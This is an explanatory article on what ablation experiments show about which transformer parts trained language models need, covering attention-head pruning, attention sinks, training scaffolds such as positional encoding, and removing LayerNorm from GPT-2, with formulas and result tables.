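# Which Parts of a Transformer Does a Trained Model Need? Evidence from Removing Them

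## What are the parts of a transformer, and how can one test whether a part is needed?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all large language models. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation. It stacks many copies of a block made of attention heads, feed-forward layers, normalization layers and residual connections, and uses a positional encoding to mark the order of the words. Engineers introduced some of these parts, especially normalization, to keep training stable, so it is unclear what those parts contribute after training.

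Researchers test whether a transformer needs a part by removing it. Some want smaller and faster models, and others want models whose inner workings are easier to analyze. A part may help a model learn but do little after training, so results that seem contradictory can both be true. One group may find that removing a part from a trained model barely hurts its performance, while another finds that a model trained without the same part ends up clearly worse.

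### One token through one block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes, is a convenient example because many removal experiments use it. According to *Beyond Importance* (2026), the smallest version has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each, and it represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers.

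This running vector is the token's residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token (the embedding) plus, in GPT-2, a learned vector for the token's position. Each block then adds two more vectors to it, one from attention and one from the feed-forward layer, also called the MLP. With $x_i$ for the stream at token $i$, the two updates are:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_1),\dots,\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\big)$$

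$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\big)$$

The "$x_i\,+$" on the right-hand side is the residual connection. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. This makes removal experiments practical, because deleting a layer or a head removes one term from the sum and the next block still receives the rest.

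LN stands for LayerNorm, the normalization layer. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}(x_k-\mu)^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division by $\sigma$ matters most, because $\sigma$ depends on the token's own vector and so no fixed matrix can replace this step. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean. Both equations above normalize a layer's input but not the stream itself, which is called pre-norm.

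Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between tokens. Each head multiplies the normalized vectors by three learned matrices and so obtains, for every token, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ determines how much weight $j$ receives:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

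The number $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the smallest GPT-2. This formula is the softmax; it makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one, so a head's result is a weighted average of values. The attention layer multiplies each head's average by that head's output matrix $W_O^h$ and adds up the results of all $H$ heads:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i=\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_O^{h}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha^{h}_{ij}\,v^{h}_j$$

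Most descriptions of the transformer join the heads' outputs end to end and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum of separate contributions, one from each head, which makes it clear that one can remove a single head without changing the others.

The condition $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The positional encoding gives the model each token's position. Without it, shuffling the tokens before a given token doesn't change a single attention layer's output at that token, as Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. Newer models mostly use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the match between them depends on the distance $j-i$.

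The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's normalized vector by a matrix that typically makes it four times longer, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to the original length.

Later models keep this basic structure. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a larger model with 36 blocks, a residual stream of 2,880 numbers, pre-norm placement, RMSNorm and rotary encoding. The model departs from this structure mainly in the feed-forward step, where a small router picks 4 of 128 alternative networks for each token. Experiments on GPT-2 therefore test a much smaller version of a design that is still in use.

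### How to read a difference in loss

After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. This yields one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over a long text, in nats per token, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to the uncertainty in rolling a fair twelve-sided die.

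Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a given rise in loss multiplies perplexity by the same factor whatever the starting loss. A rise of 0.03 nats multiplies it by $e^{0.03}\approx1.03$, an increase of about 3 per cent. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report a rise of about 0.03 nats after they removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Loss on web text rose by 0.0253, from 2.4799 to 2.5052, and perplexity rose from 11.94 to 12.25.

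For comparison, the next smaller GPT-2, with its LayerNorms in place and similar fine-tuning, had a loss of 2.6240 on the same text, 0.144 nats above the XL version. Removing all normalization thus raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as moving to the next smaller model did.

A difference in loss also has to exceed the noise, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed end at slightly different losses. In *Does the Mixer Matter?*, Kirouane (2026) trained small Greek-English models with three seeds per main design. The difference in loss between two designs had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.004 to 0.009 nats on English and 0.012 to 0.016 on Greek. Leaving out rotary encoding raised the loss by much more, 0.133 nats on English and 0.101 on Greek, although Kirouane ran this variant with only one seed. A minor change involving a short convolution moved the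 loss by 0.005 or 0.006, which could be chance.

The amount of noise differs between set-ups. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) trained models on simple children's stories with six seeds per design, and the losses of their standard models had a standard deviation of only 0.001 to 0.0025. Phasing out the normalization inside the blocks raised the loss of their largest model by 0.009, a clear difference at that noise level but one that would have been too small to detect in Kirouane's Greek results.

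A part can also lower the loss and still not be worth keeping. In *Model Carving*, Zheng and Sharma (2026) compare how much a layer lowers the loss with how much the loss would fall if the layer's computing time were spent on more training text. Suppose multiplying the amount of text by $e\approx2.72$ would lower the loss by 0.1 nats, and a layer takes 2 per cent of the computation. From the start of the run, the layer must then lower the loss by about $0.1\times0.02=0.002$ nats to be worth keeping. Zheng and Sharma build this comparison into training, which shrinks layers below the threshold to nothing and removes them. A layer then counts as needed only if it lowers the loss by at least as much as the extra text would, which is a stricter standard than most removal experiments apply.

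### Four kinds of test

The simplest experiment is to delete a part from a trained model, change nothing else, and measure how much worse the model performs. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did this for attention heads in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They put a factor $\xi_h$ in front of each head's term in the sum, with $\xi_h=1$ for a normal head and $\xi_h=0$ for a deleted one. If the score hardly changes, the trained model can do without that head, at least on that test set and as long as the other heads stay. When two heads do the same job, the model can do without either one, but perhaps not both.

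A large drop is harder to interpret. Perhaps the part supplied something that nothing else in the model supplies. Or perhaps the later layers had merely adjusted to its presence, and now receive inputs unlike any they met in training. (The outcome also depends on what the experimenter writes in place of the missing output, and on how far later layers make up for the loss.)

Brief fine-tuning after the deletion helps distinguish these explanations. If it restores the loss, weights close to the original ones can perform about as well without the part. Baroni and colleagues found that removing all the LayerNorms at once damaged GPT-2 beyond repair, so they removed them one at a time and let the loss settle after each removal. This took 800 training steps in total for GPT-2 XL. Deletion without fine-tuning would have led one to conclude that the model could not function without LayerNorm.

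Such an experiment needs a control, because fine-tuning changes the loss by itself. The fair comparison is with a copy of GPT-2 XL that went through the same 800 steps with its LayerNorms in place. That copy has a loss of 2.4799 on the web text, while the version without LayerNorm has a loss of 2.5052. The model as OpenAI released it has a loss of 2.5567, so comparing the version without LayerNorm only to the released model would wrongly suggest that the removal had improved it. The amount of fine-tuning also matters, because with enough of it the experiment becomes a new training run, and one can learn little from its success about the original model.

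One can also leave the part out from the beginning and train a new model on the same data, as Kirouane did with rotary encoding. This shows whether training can reach a good model without the part, but not whether existing models use it, since the new model may have found another way to do the task. Failure is again ambiguous, because there may be no weights that work without the part, or training may not have found them. The learning rate and other settings also often come from the standard design, which can put the altered one at a disadvantage. Kirouane used one recipe for all designs without tuning it for each.

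Freezing or replacing a part can reveal more than removing it, because it can show which of the part's properties are useful. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained one transformer whose query and key matrices stayed at their random starting values, and another, called MixiT, in which a fixed random matrix replaced the attention weights. Both models mix information between tokens, but the mixing depends on the text only in the first. If the first model succeeds at a task where MixiT fails, the task requires attention that responds to the input but does not require learned queries and keys. However, success with a frozen part does not prove that the part is unnecessary, because the layers around it are trained and can learn to use whatever the random matrix computes.

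### Needed for training, or needed by the finished model?

Deleting a part from a trained model, with or without brief fine-tuning afterward, tests whether the finished model needs it, while training a new model without the part tests whether it is needed for training. Understanding a part's role requires both results. If a part can be removed after training, but leaving it out from the start makes training fail or produces a worse model, then it helps training more than it serves the finished computation.

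Gelberg and colleagues argue that positional encodings are a "temporary scaffold". They trained three models of half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens. One kept its rotary encoding throughout, one never had any, and one had it removed after 14 billion tokens. The model that lost its encoding late performed as well as the one that kept it, and better than the one that never had it.

A similar case comes from a recurrent network that stores information about earlier inputs in a matrix. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) describes an extra operation on what the network retrieves from that matrix. Fading out the operation over the last 30 per cent of training left a standard network, and 12 of 16 runs finished at 95.4 to 99.8 per cent accuracy.

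*Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of small experiments in which all four combinations of "needed" and "not needed" occur. The transformers have about 35,000 parameters and two extra terms in their attention scores. The position bias depends on the distance between tokens, and the content bias depends on the similarity of their embeddings. The experimenters can turn each term down to zero. In the recall task, the model sees pairs of keys and values and has to give the value that belongs to a key. Results for this task are shares of correct answers. In the regression task, the model has to continue a linear function from examples. Results for this task are errors, so lower is better.

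| | Finished model works without the part | Finished model does much worse without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training works without the part** | Dispensable. Content bias, recall: 0.794 with it, 0.791 after removal, 0.783 if never present | Relied on, but replaceable. Position bias, regression: error 0.066 with it, 0.130 after removal, 0.072 if never present |
| **Training fails or ends worse without it** | Training aid. Position bias, recall, faded out during training: 0.734 without it, 0.091 if never present | Needed for both. Position bias, recall, ordinary training: 0.772 with it, 0.095 after removal, 0.091 if never present |

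The position bias in the recall task appears in two cells, which differ only in how the model was trained. In ordinary training, the model came to depend on the bias. In the other case, Yang and colleagues held the bias at half strength for 600 steps, faded it out over the next 450, and trained without it up to step 3,600. The fade had to be gradual. Accuracy reached only 0.293 when they switched the bias off abruptly at step 1,050, and 0.178 when they trained a normally trained model for 2,550 more steps without the bias.

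These are toy models on artificial tasks, and removing the rotary encoding from Gelberg's much larger models in a single step did no lasting harm. Still, the recall results show that a failed removal is evidence only about the model tested and the method used to remove the part. A model that works without the part is enough to show that the part can be removed.

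## How many of its attention heads does a trained model use?

In 2019 two concurrent studies found that a trained transformer can lose many of its attention heads and still perform almost as well. Both studied machine translation. A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. It has attention heads in three places. Encoder self-attention moves information between the words of the source sentence, decoder self-attention does the same for the words of the translation written so far, and encoder-decoder attention brings information from the source sentence into the decoder. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

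### Removing one head, and removing many

Michel and colleagues took an English-French model with six layers in each half and 16 heads in each attention layer. With all its heads the model scored 36.05 BLEU. They then set the mask factor $\xi_h$ to zero for one encoder head at a time. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and for half of those 8 the score went up. (At the significance level they used, p < 0.01, about one test in 96 would come out significant by chance.)

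They also cut individual layers down to their one best head. This did little harm in most layers of the translation model and in all 12 layers of BERT, a text-analysis model from Google that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The largest loss by far came in the translation model's last encoder-decoder layer, where going from 16 heads to one lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points, more than a third.

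All these tests leave the rest of the model intact. To remove heads from all layers together, one has to decide which should go first, and there are far too many combinations to try. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

This is the average, over texts $x$, of how steeply the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes when one turns the head down slightly. The absolute value prevents texts where the head helps from cancelling out texts where it hurts. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for every head, so the ranking takes little compute.

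Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10 per cent, starting with those ranked lowest by gradient. They could remove about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's without a noticeable loss, but beyond that performance dropped sharply. On three other tasks, BERT's limit was 50 or 60 per cent. So although nearly any one of the translation model's encoder heads could be removed alone, only about a fifth of all its heads could be removed together. Removing heads in order of their single-removal effects worked less well than using the gradient ranking. Most of those effects were about a tenth of a BLEU point, which may be too small to rank heads reliably.

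The effect of removing heads also depended on the kind of attention. With only 20 per cent of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention, the model still produced reasonable translations, with BLEU scores around 30. Translation collapsed when more than 60 per cent of the encoder-decoder heads were removed. This is unsurprising, since the source sentence reaches the translation only through encoder-decoder attention.

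### Letting the rest of the model adjust

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads, because they went on training the model while it lost them. Their encoder had six layers of eight heads, 48 in all. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and wanted to penalize the number of gates that are not zero, a count known as the L0 norm. Such a count jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful gradient, so training cannot reduce it directly. They therefore made each gate random, with a learned probability of being exactly zero, and penalized the expected number of open gates:

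$$L(\theta,\phi)=L_{\text{xent}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{h}\big(1-P(g_h=0\mid\phi_h)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\phi$ for the settings of the gates. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost certain to be open or almost certain to be closed, so one can delete the closed heads and use the rest as a normal transformer. In the encoder experiments, Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that it could not take over the functions of the deleted heads.

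Removing 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads lowered its BLEU score by 0.15 on news and similar text translated from English to Russian. On film subtitles, which have shorter and simpler sentences, removing 44 of the 48 heads lowered the score by 0.25.

Many of the surviving heads had a recognizable role. Positional heads put their largest weight on the word directly before or after the current one at least 90 per cent of the time. Syntactic heads connected grammatically related words. On subtitles, for example, the best head attended from a direct object to its verb 84 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent accuracy for always guessing the most common distance between them. One head in the first layer attended mainly to the rarest words in the sentence. All these roles remained with 17 heads left, but with fewer heads they began to merge, and some positional heads started to track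 grammatical relations too.

Voita and colleagues conclude that specialized heads matter most, because they were the last to be removed. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) qualifies this with evidence from a different task, summarizing news articles. Some of the model's heads specialized in neighbouring words, parts of speech or names, including one that focused on places. Deleting any single head made no significant difference to the quality of the summaries, except for one head that the model uses to copy words from the article. An otherwise identical model trained from a different random seed had no head for places. A head can thus have a recognizable role without the model depending on it.

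Baan and colleagues applied the gating method to a summarization model and could remove 34 of its 64 heads, while the score for word overlap with human summaries went from 38.76 to 38.67. All the heads that attended to neighbouring words remained, and they made up almost half of those left. The results for these heads agree with those from translation.

Ranking heads by their individual importance has a weakness: two heads that do the same thing can both rank high, and a pruned model may then keep both and lose something else. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, try to keep a set of heads that differ from one another. Their method works on classification tasks and has four steps:

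- Record each head's attention weights on many texts, resize them to a common grid, and compute their mean and variance for each class of text.
- Measure how well each head's weights distinguish one class from another, and group heads with similar profiles into clusters. A rule that looks for diminishing returns sets the number of clusters.
- Keep the head with the highest gradient importance in each cluster, with at least one head per layer.
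- Fine-tune the pruned model for three passes through the training data.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of two sizes of BERT after this procedure. The figures in brackets are the share of heads kept. The first task is to sort film reviews into five grades of sentiment. The second is the sentence-inference task that Michel and colleagues used.

| Model and task | All heads | Moderate pruning | Heavy pruning |
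|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, sentiment | 56.8 | 55.5 (47.0) | 53.3 (15.3) |
| BERT-base, sentiment | 53.6 | 52.7 (47.9) | 51.0 (18.1) |
| BERT-large, inference | 86.5 | 85.9 (45.7) | 84.0 (14.8) |
| BERT-base, inference | 84.2 | 83.0 (47.2) | 81.8 (19.4) |

Most of this difference seems to come from fine-tuning rather than from the choice of complementary heads. Two of the rival methods did no fine-tuning after pruning, and they fell to 48.8 and 57.8 per cent on the inference task with the heavily pruned BERT-large. A third, which trains the weights and the choice of heads together, reached 84.5 per cent, slightly above the new method.

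Livertovsky and colleagues also compared which heads the last two methods kept in one BERT-base model. With 69 of 144 heads left, the two selections shared 36 heads, compared with about 33 expected by chance. With 26 left, they shared 11, compared with about 5 by chance. Both pruned models worked, though the one from the new method was two or three points more accurate. At least at moderate pruning, BERT doesn't seem to need a fixed set of heads, provided the rest of the model can adjust.

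### Heads that attend mostly to the first token

BERT and the early translation models are small and old. Much of the work on redundant heads in current language models concerns attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. In many models, the attention then goes to the first token, the sink, which is usually a special marker that opens every text and has no meaning. Its value vector tends to be very short, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

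Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, used this to decide which heads to remove from models of the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families. They gave head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a sink score, the average weight it puts on the first token over all $T$ positions in a text:

$$S^{(\ell,h)}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{t,0}$$

They first deleted heads one by one and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Deleting a head with a high sink score hardly changed the result in any of the three models they tested this way. Deleting a head with a low score had more varied effects and occasionally lowered accuracy. Sink heads were most common in the later layers, which may help explain why other researchers have found those layers easier to prune.

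Next they removed the highest-scoring heads together, leaving the first and last blocks intact, and did not fine-tune or otherwise correct the model afterward. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 10.21, 11.27 | 0.648, 0.641 |
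| Gemma-3-4B | 25% | 10.21, 16.03 | 0.648, 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 10.18, 13.61 | 0.716, 0.694 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 7.71, 11.25 | 0.673, 0.669 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 7.71, 20.55 | 0.673, 0.631 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 17.31, 19.87 | 0.649, 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 17.31, 34.87 | 0.649, 0.602 |

Removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads lowered its average accuracy by only 0.042 but almost tripled its perplexity. That increase in perplexity corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.98 nats per token, nearly seven times the difference in loss on web text between GPT-2 XL and the next smaller GPT-2 model.

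One reason for the divergence is that a multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities of a few given answers, so the model can become much worse at predicting text in general and still rank the right answer first. The average also understates the loss, because guessing alone would score about 0.34 on these eight tests. Llama-3.1-8B lost about an eighth of its margin over guessing. On MMLU its accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.524, a loss of about a third of its margin on that test.

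Pruning lowered scores more on tests that require the model to write out an answer than on multiple-choice tests. After Sok and colleagues removed 12.5 per cent of the heads, Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, fell from 0.491 to 0.445, and Gemma-3-12B's fell from 0.715 to 0.667. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.861 to 0.317, although its multiple-choice average had dropped by only 0.006. Errors can build up over a long solution, so damage too small to change a multiple-choice answer may still make the final answer wrong.

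Perplexity isn't a reliable substitute for such tests either. A rival method, which ranks heads by the size of their weights and inputs, left Llama-3.1-8B with a perplexity of 10.75 at 25 per cent, about half that of the sink method. But the model's multiple-choice accuracy was lower than with the sink method, at 0.572.

The sink score has been less dependable in other models. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports deletions of single heads from models that process text along with other media, such as sound and images. Among heads with similarly high sink scores, deleting some markedly improved performance, while deleting others clearly harmed it. The value vectors of the sink tokens were short overall but not small in every dimension, so a head that attends to them may still pass on something useful.

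A high average score may also mislead because a head that is off on most texts could still matter on the few where it is on. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), drawing on earlier work, describes the sink as a kind of switch that turns a head off when the head has nothing to contribute. Sok and colleagues computed their scores on MMLU questions, and a head that is idle on exam questions might be active on a long calculation. Some heads, for instance, matter mainly for in-context retrieval.

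Heavier pruning without retraining severely damages a model, whichever criterion is used to choose the heads. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) compares several ways of ranking heads on five models. On Mistral, a language model of the same general type as Llama, one of the paper's methods gave the best perplexity with 12.5 per cent of heads removed, 14.27. With half the heads removed, three methods that don't use gradients gave perplexities of 553, 872 and 1,072, and a model with perplexity that high is useless. A gradient-based ranking did better.

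### Redundant for one task, needed for another

These limits depend partly on how well the experimenter chooses which heads to remove. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads (61 per cent) without changing any of its weights. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. When they removed the same number of heads at random, perplexity rose to 146.82.

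They found the 471 heads to keep by learning an on-off gate for each head, as Voita and colleagues had done, but they kept the model's weights frozen. The training penalized open gates and any rise in loss above the full model's. This method evaluates heads in combination, while a gradient ranking scores each head with all the others present. The 20 per cent of heads that Michel and colleagues could remove from their translation model is therefore a limit for their ranking, and a better search might have found more heads to remove.

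The improvement in perplexity may partly reflect an advantage that the full model did not have. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro learned the gates on Wikipedia text and then tested on different passages from the same collection. Choosing 1,200 switches to suit one kind of text is a mild form of training on it. When they learned the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the procedure kept a different set of heads, 642 in all, and accuracy on LAMBADA went from 0.613 to 0.615. They scored each pruned model on the benchmark that guided its pruning, so these results don't show how well a set of heads chosen for one benchmark does on another.

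Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested one other ability, reciting passages from the training data. They collected 5,590 sequences for which GPT-2 XL, given the first 16 tokens, produced the next 16 exactly. With the heads chosen for Wikipedia text, it could complete only 315 of them. Two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, kept about 60 per cent of their heads and had slightly better perplexity than before, but lost more than three quarters of the passages they had been able to recite.

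In exact recitation, a single wrong token counts as failure. If errors at different tokens were independent, a model that got each token right 84 per cent of the time would complete 16 in a row in only about 6 per cent of cases, which is roughly the pruned GPT-2 XL's rate. The heads may therefore have made the model more certain of these passages without storing them. Consistent with this, pruning reduced the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorized text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text.

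This loss is welcome to someone who wants a model that doesn't reproduce private or copyrighted text. It also means that the model was using the 729 heads for something that perplexity on Wikipedia text doesn't measure.

### Why train with more heads than survive?

If a finished model can do without so many heads, it would take less compute never to train them. Attempts to train models with fewer heads from the start have had mixed results. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, reported that a model with eight heads per layer scored almost 1 BLEU point higher than a model of the same size with one, as Voita and colleagues note.

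Voita and colleagues examined the question more directly by pruning heads of all three kinds, then training new models from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones. The full model had 144 heads, 48 of each kind.

| Heads left (of 144) | News text: pruned | News text: trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.60 | n/a |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
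| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

With about half the heads, the pruned models and the models trained from scratch scored close to each other. With fewer heads, the models trained from scratch were 0.4 to 0.5 BLEU points behind, and the pattern on subtitles was similar. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn the important roles when a model starts with only a few. But the pruned models had also trained for longer, since they were fully trained before going through a second round, and this may account for some of the gap. The gap is small in any case. A model trained from scratch with 26 heads scored 1.2 BLEU points below the full model, and one pruned to the same 26 scored 0.7 below.

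Some heads become redundant early in training, but not immediately. Michel and colleagues trained a smaller German-English model and repeated their pruning experiment after every epoch, or pass through the training data. After the first and second epochs, the score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, so most heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch onward, the model kept 85 to 90 per cent of its score with up to 40 per cent of its heads removed.

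A toy experiment had a different outcome. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) follows a transformer with four layers of four heads through a transition in its training. Before the transition, deleting any single head raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats. In the middle of it, one head in the first layer stood out, at 1.41 nats in one version of the task, with the other three at 1.0 to 1.3. Afterward all four heads of that layer were critical, and deleting any one of them cost 3.1 to 3.7 nats. Training does not always produce spare heads, then. It may do so only where a model has more heads than its task requires. (The experiment replaced each head's output with zeros, so the figures may overstate what the heads contribute.)

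In *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2022) attribute the unequal importance of heads to a flaw in training that leaves the model dependent on particular ones. They masked some heads during training so that the model could not rely on them, and translation improved for several language pairs. On this view, better training could have made use of some of the heads that pruning removes.

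Another possibility is that training needs a certain arrangement of heads. In *Multi-head or Single-head?*, Liu, Liu and Han (2021) kept the total number of heads the same but stacked them one per layer. They turned a translation model with six layers of eight heads in each half into one with 48 single-head layers in each half. They also made each feed-forward layer smaller, so that the number of parameters hardly changed.

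The deep translation model at first failed to train. With Admin, a special way of setting the initial weights, it trained normally and reached 28.40 BLEU, against 27.90 for the ordinary design. The deep version of BERT-large replaced 24 layers of 16 heads with 384 single-head layers. It also needed Admin, and its accuracy on sentence inference was 87.7 per cent, against 86.3 for the original. A 144-layer version of BERT-base trained without special measures and scored 85.6, against 84.4 for the original.

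Liu and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of having several heads in a layer is stable training, because the model can be shallower. If so, having several heads in a layer helps training more than it helps the finished model. But their models with one head per layer had just as many heads in total, and each head could build on the output of the one before it, which heads in the same layer cannot do. The experiment therefore does not show that a model could be trained with fewer heads. Extra depth can also make a model slower, because a computer can process the heads of one layer at the same time but has to work through 384 layers in order.

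In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study the question in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model is a single attention layer that averages the outputs of its $H$ heads. It receives a sequence of random vectors, one of which contains a signal, and has to return that vector. The signal is a mixture of $F$ hidden directions that are the same in every sequence.

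If the signal has a nonzero average, all heads first move together toward that average and are nearly identical. They then separate and learn the remaining directions, strongest first. The time before they separate grows with the logarithm of the vectors' length, because the heads start out almost alike and only small random differences can set them apart.

Sagitova and colleagues then removed heads from the trained layer one at a time, rescaling the output to compensate. With 8 heads and 4 hidden directions, they could remove about $H-F=4$ heads without much loss, which leaves roughly one head per direction. In this setting, the number of heads the trained model needs depends on the structure of the data, regardless of how many heads it had in training.

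The spare heads are not harmless here. Under the ordinary softmax, a head that matches nothing in the sequence must still spread its attention over irrelevant vectors, and this adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues compared it with a variant that adds a constant to the denominator:

$$\alpha_\ell=\frac{v\,e^{\chi_\ell}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m}e^{\chi_m}}$$

Here $\chi_\ell$ is the head's score for vector $\ell$, and $b$ and $v$ are learned numbers. When all the scores are low, $e^b$ dominates the denominator and the weights shrink toward zero, which turns the head off. This lowered the error when the signal could point in opposite directions, because no single head can match both. In large language models, the attention sink may also be a way to turn heads off. Sok and colleagues note that their sink score would stop being useful in a model with such a softmax, since unused attention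 would no longer collect on the first token. Nobody has yet tested whether such a model would have fewer redundant heads or whether they would just be harder to find.

The theory doesn't reproduce the disadvantage Voita and colleagues found for models trained with few heads. Sagitova and colleagues also studied a softmax that normalizes all heads jointly, so that heads with high scores outweigh the rest. When the signal can take only a limited number of forms, such a layer reaches the lowest possible error once it has one head for each form, so training it with more doesn't help. Their model has one layer, no residual connections and no feed-forward layers. If spare heads do help a full transformer learn, the reason is probably something the simplified model leaves out.

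## Can LayerNorm be removed from a trained GPT-2?

Removing normalization from GPT-2 affects the whole model at once, whereas pruning a head removes only one term from the residual stream. Every attention and feed-forward layer receives the residual stream through a LayerNorm, and so does the output matrix. The smallest GPT-2 has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 blocks and one at the end, and GPT-2 XL has 97.

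### Why the weights cannot absorb it

Consider a layer that multiplies its normalized input by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. Let $\Gamma$ be the diagonal matrix with the entries of $\gamma$, and let $C$ be the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries. The layer then computes

$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x)+b=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,W\Gamma C\,x+(W\beta+b)$$

After training, $W\Gamma C$ is a fixed matrix and $W\beta+b$ is a fixed vector, so researchers can compute them once and store them in place of $W$ and $b$, a step they call folding. Only the factor $1/\sigma(x)$ remains, which no fixed matrix can reproduce. Doubling $x$ doubles $\sigma(x)$, so LayerNorm returns the same vector for $x$ and $2x$ (apart from the effect of the tiny $\epsilon$), whereas a fixed matrix would double its output.

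Because of the division, a head that adds a vector to the stream also changes $\sigma$, and so changes how strongly the next layer receives what all the other parts of the model have added. Researchers tracing a single head's contribution therefore often treat $\sigma$ as a constant, which is only an approximation. The model might also use the division to compute something useful. Eric Winsor showed in 2022 that a toy network can compute complicated functions with LayerNorm as its only nonlinear step.

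### The first removal

In GPT-2, $\sigma$ is fairly similar for most tokens but much larger for the first token of a text and the markers that separate documents. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, therefore replaced $\sigma$ in GPT-2 Small with constants, one for ordinary tokens and another for these special cases.

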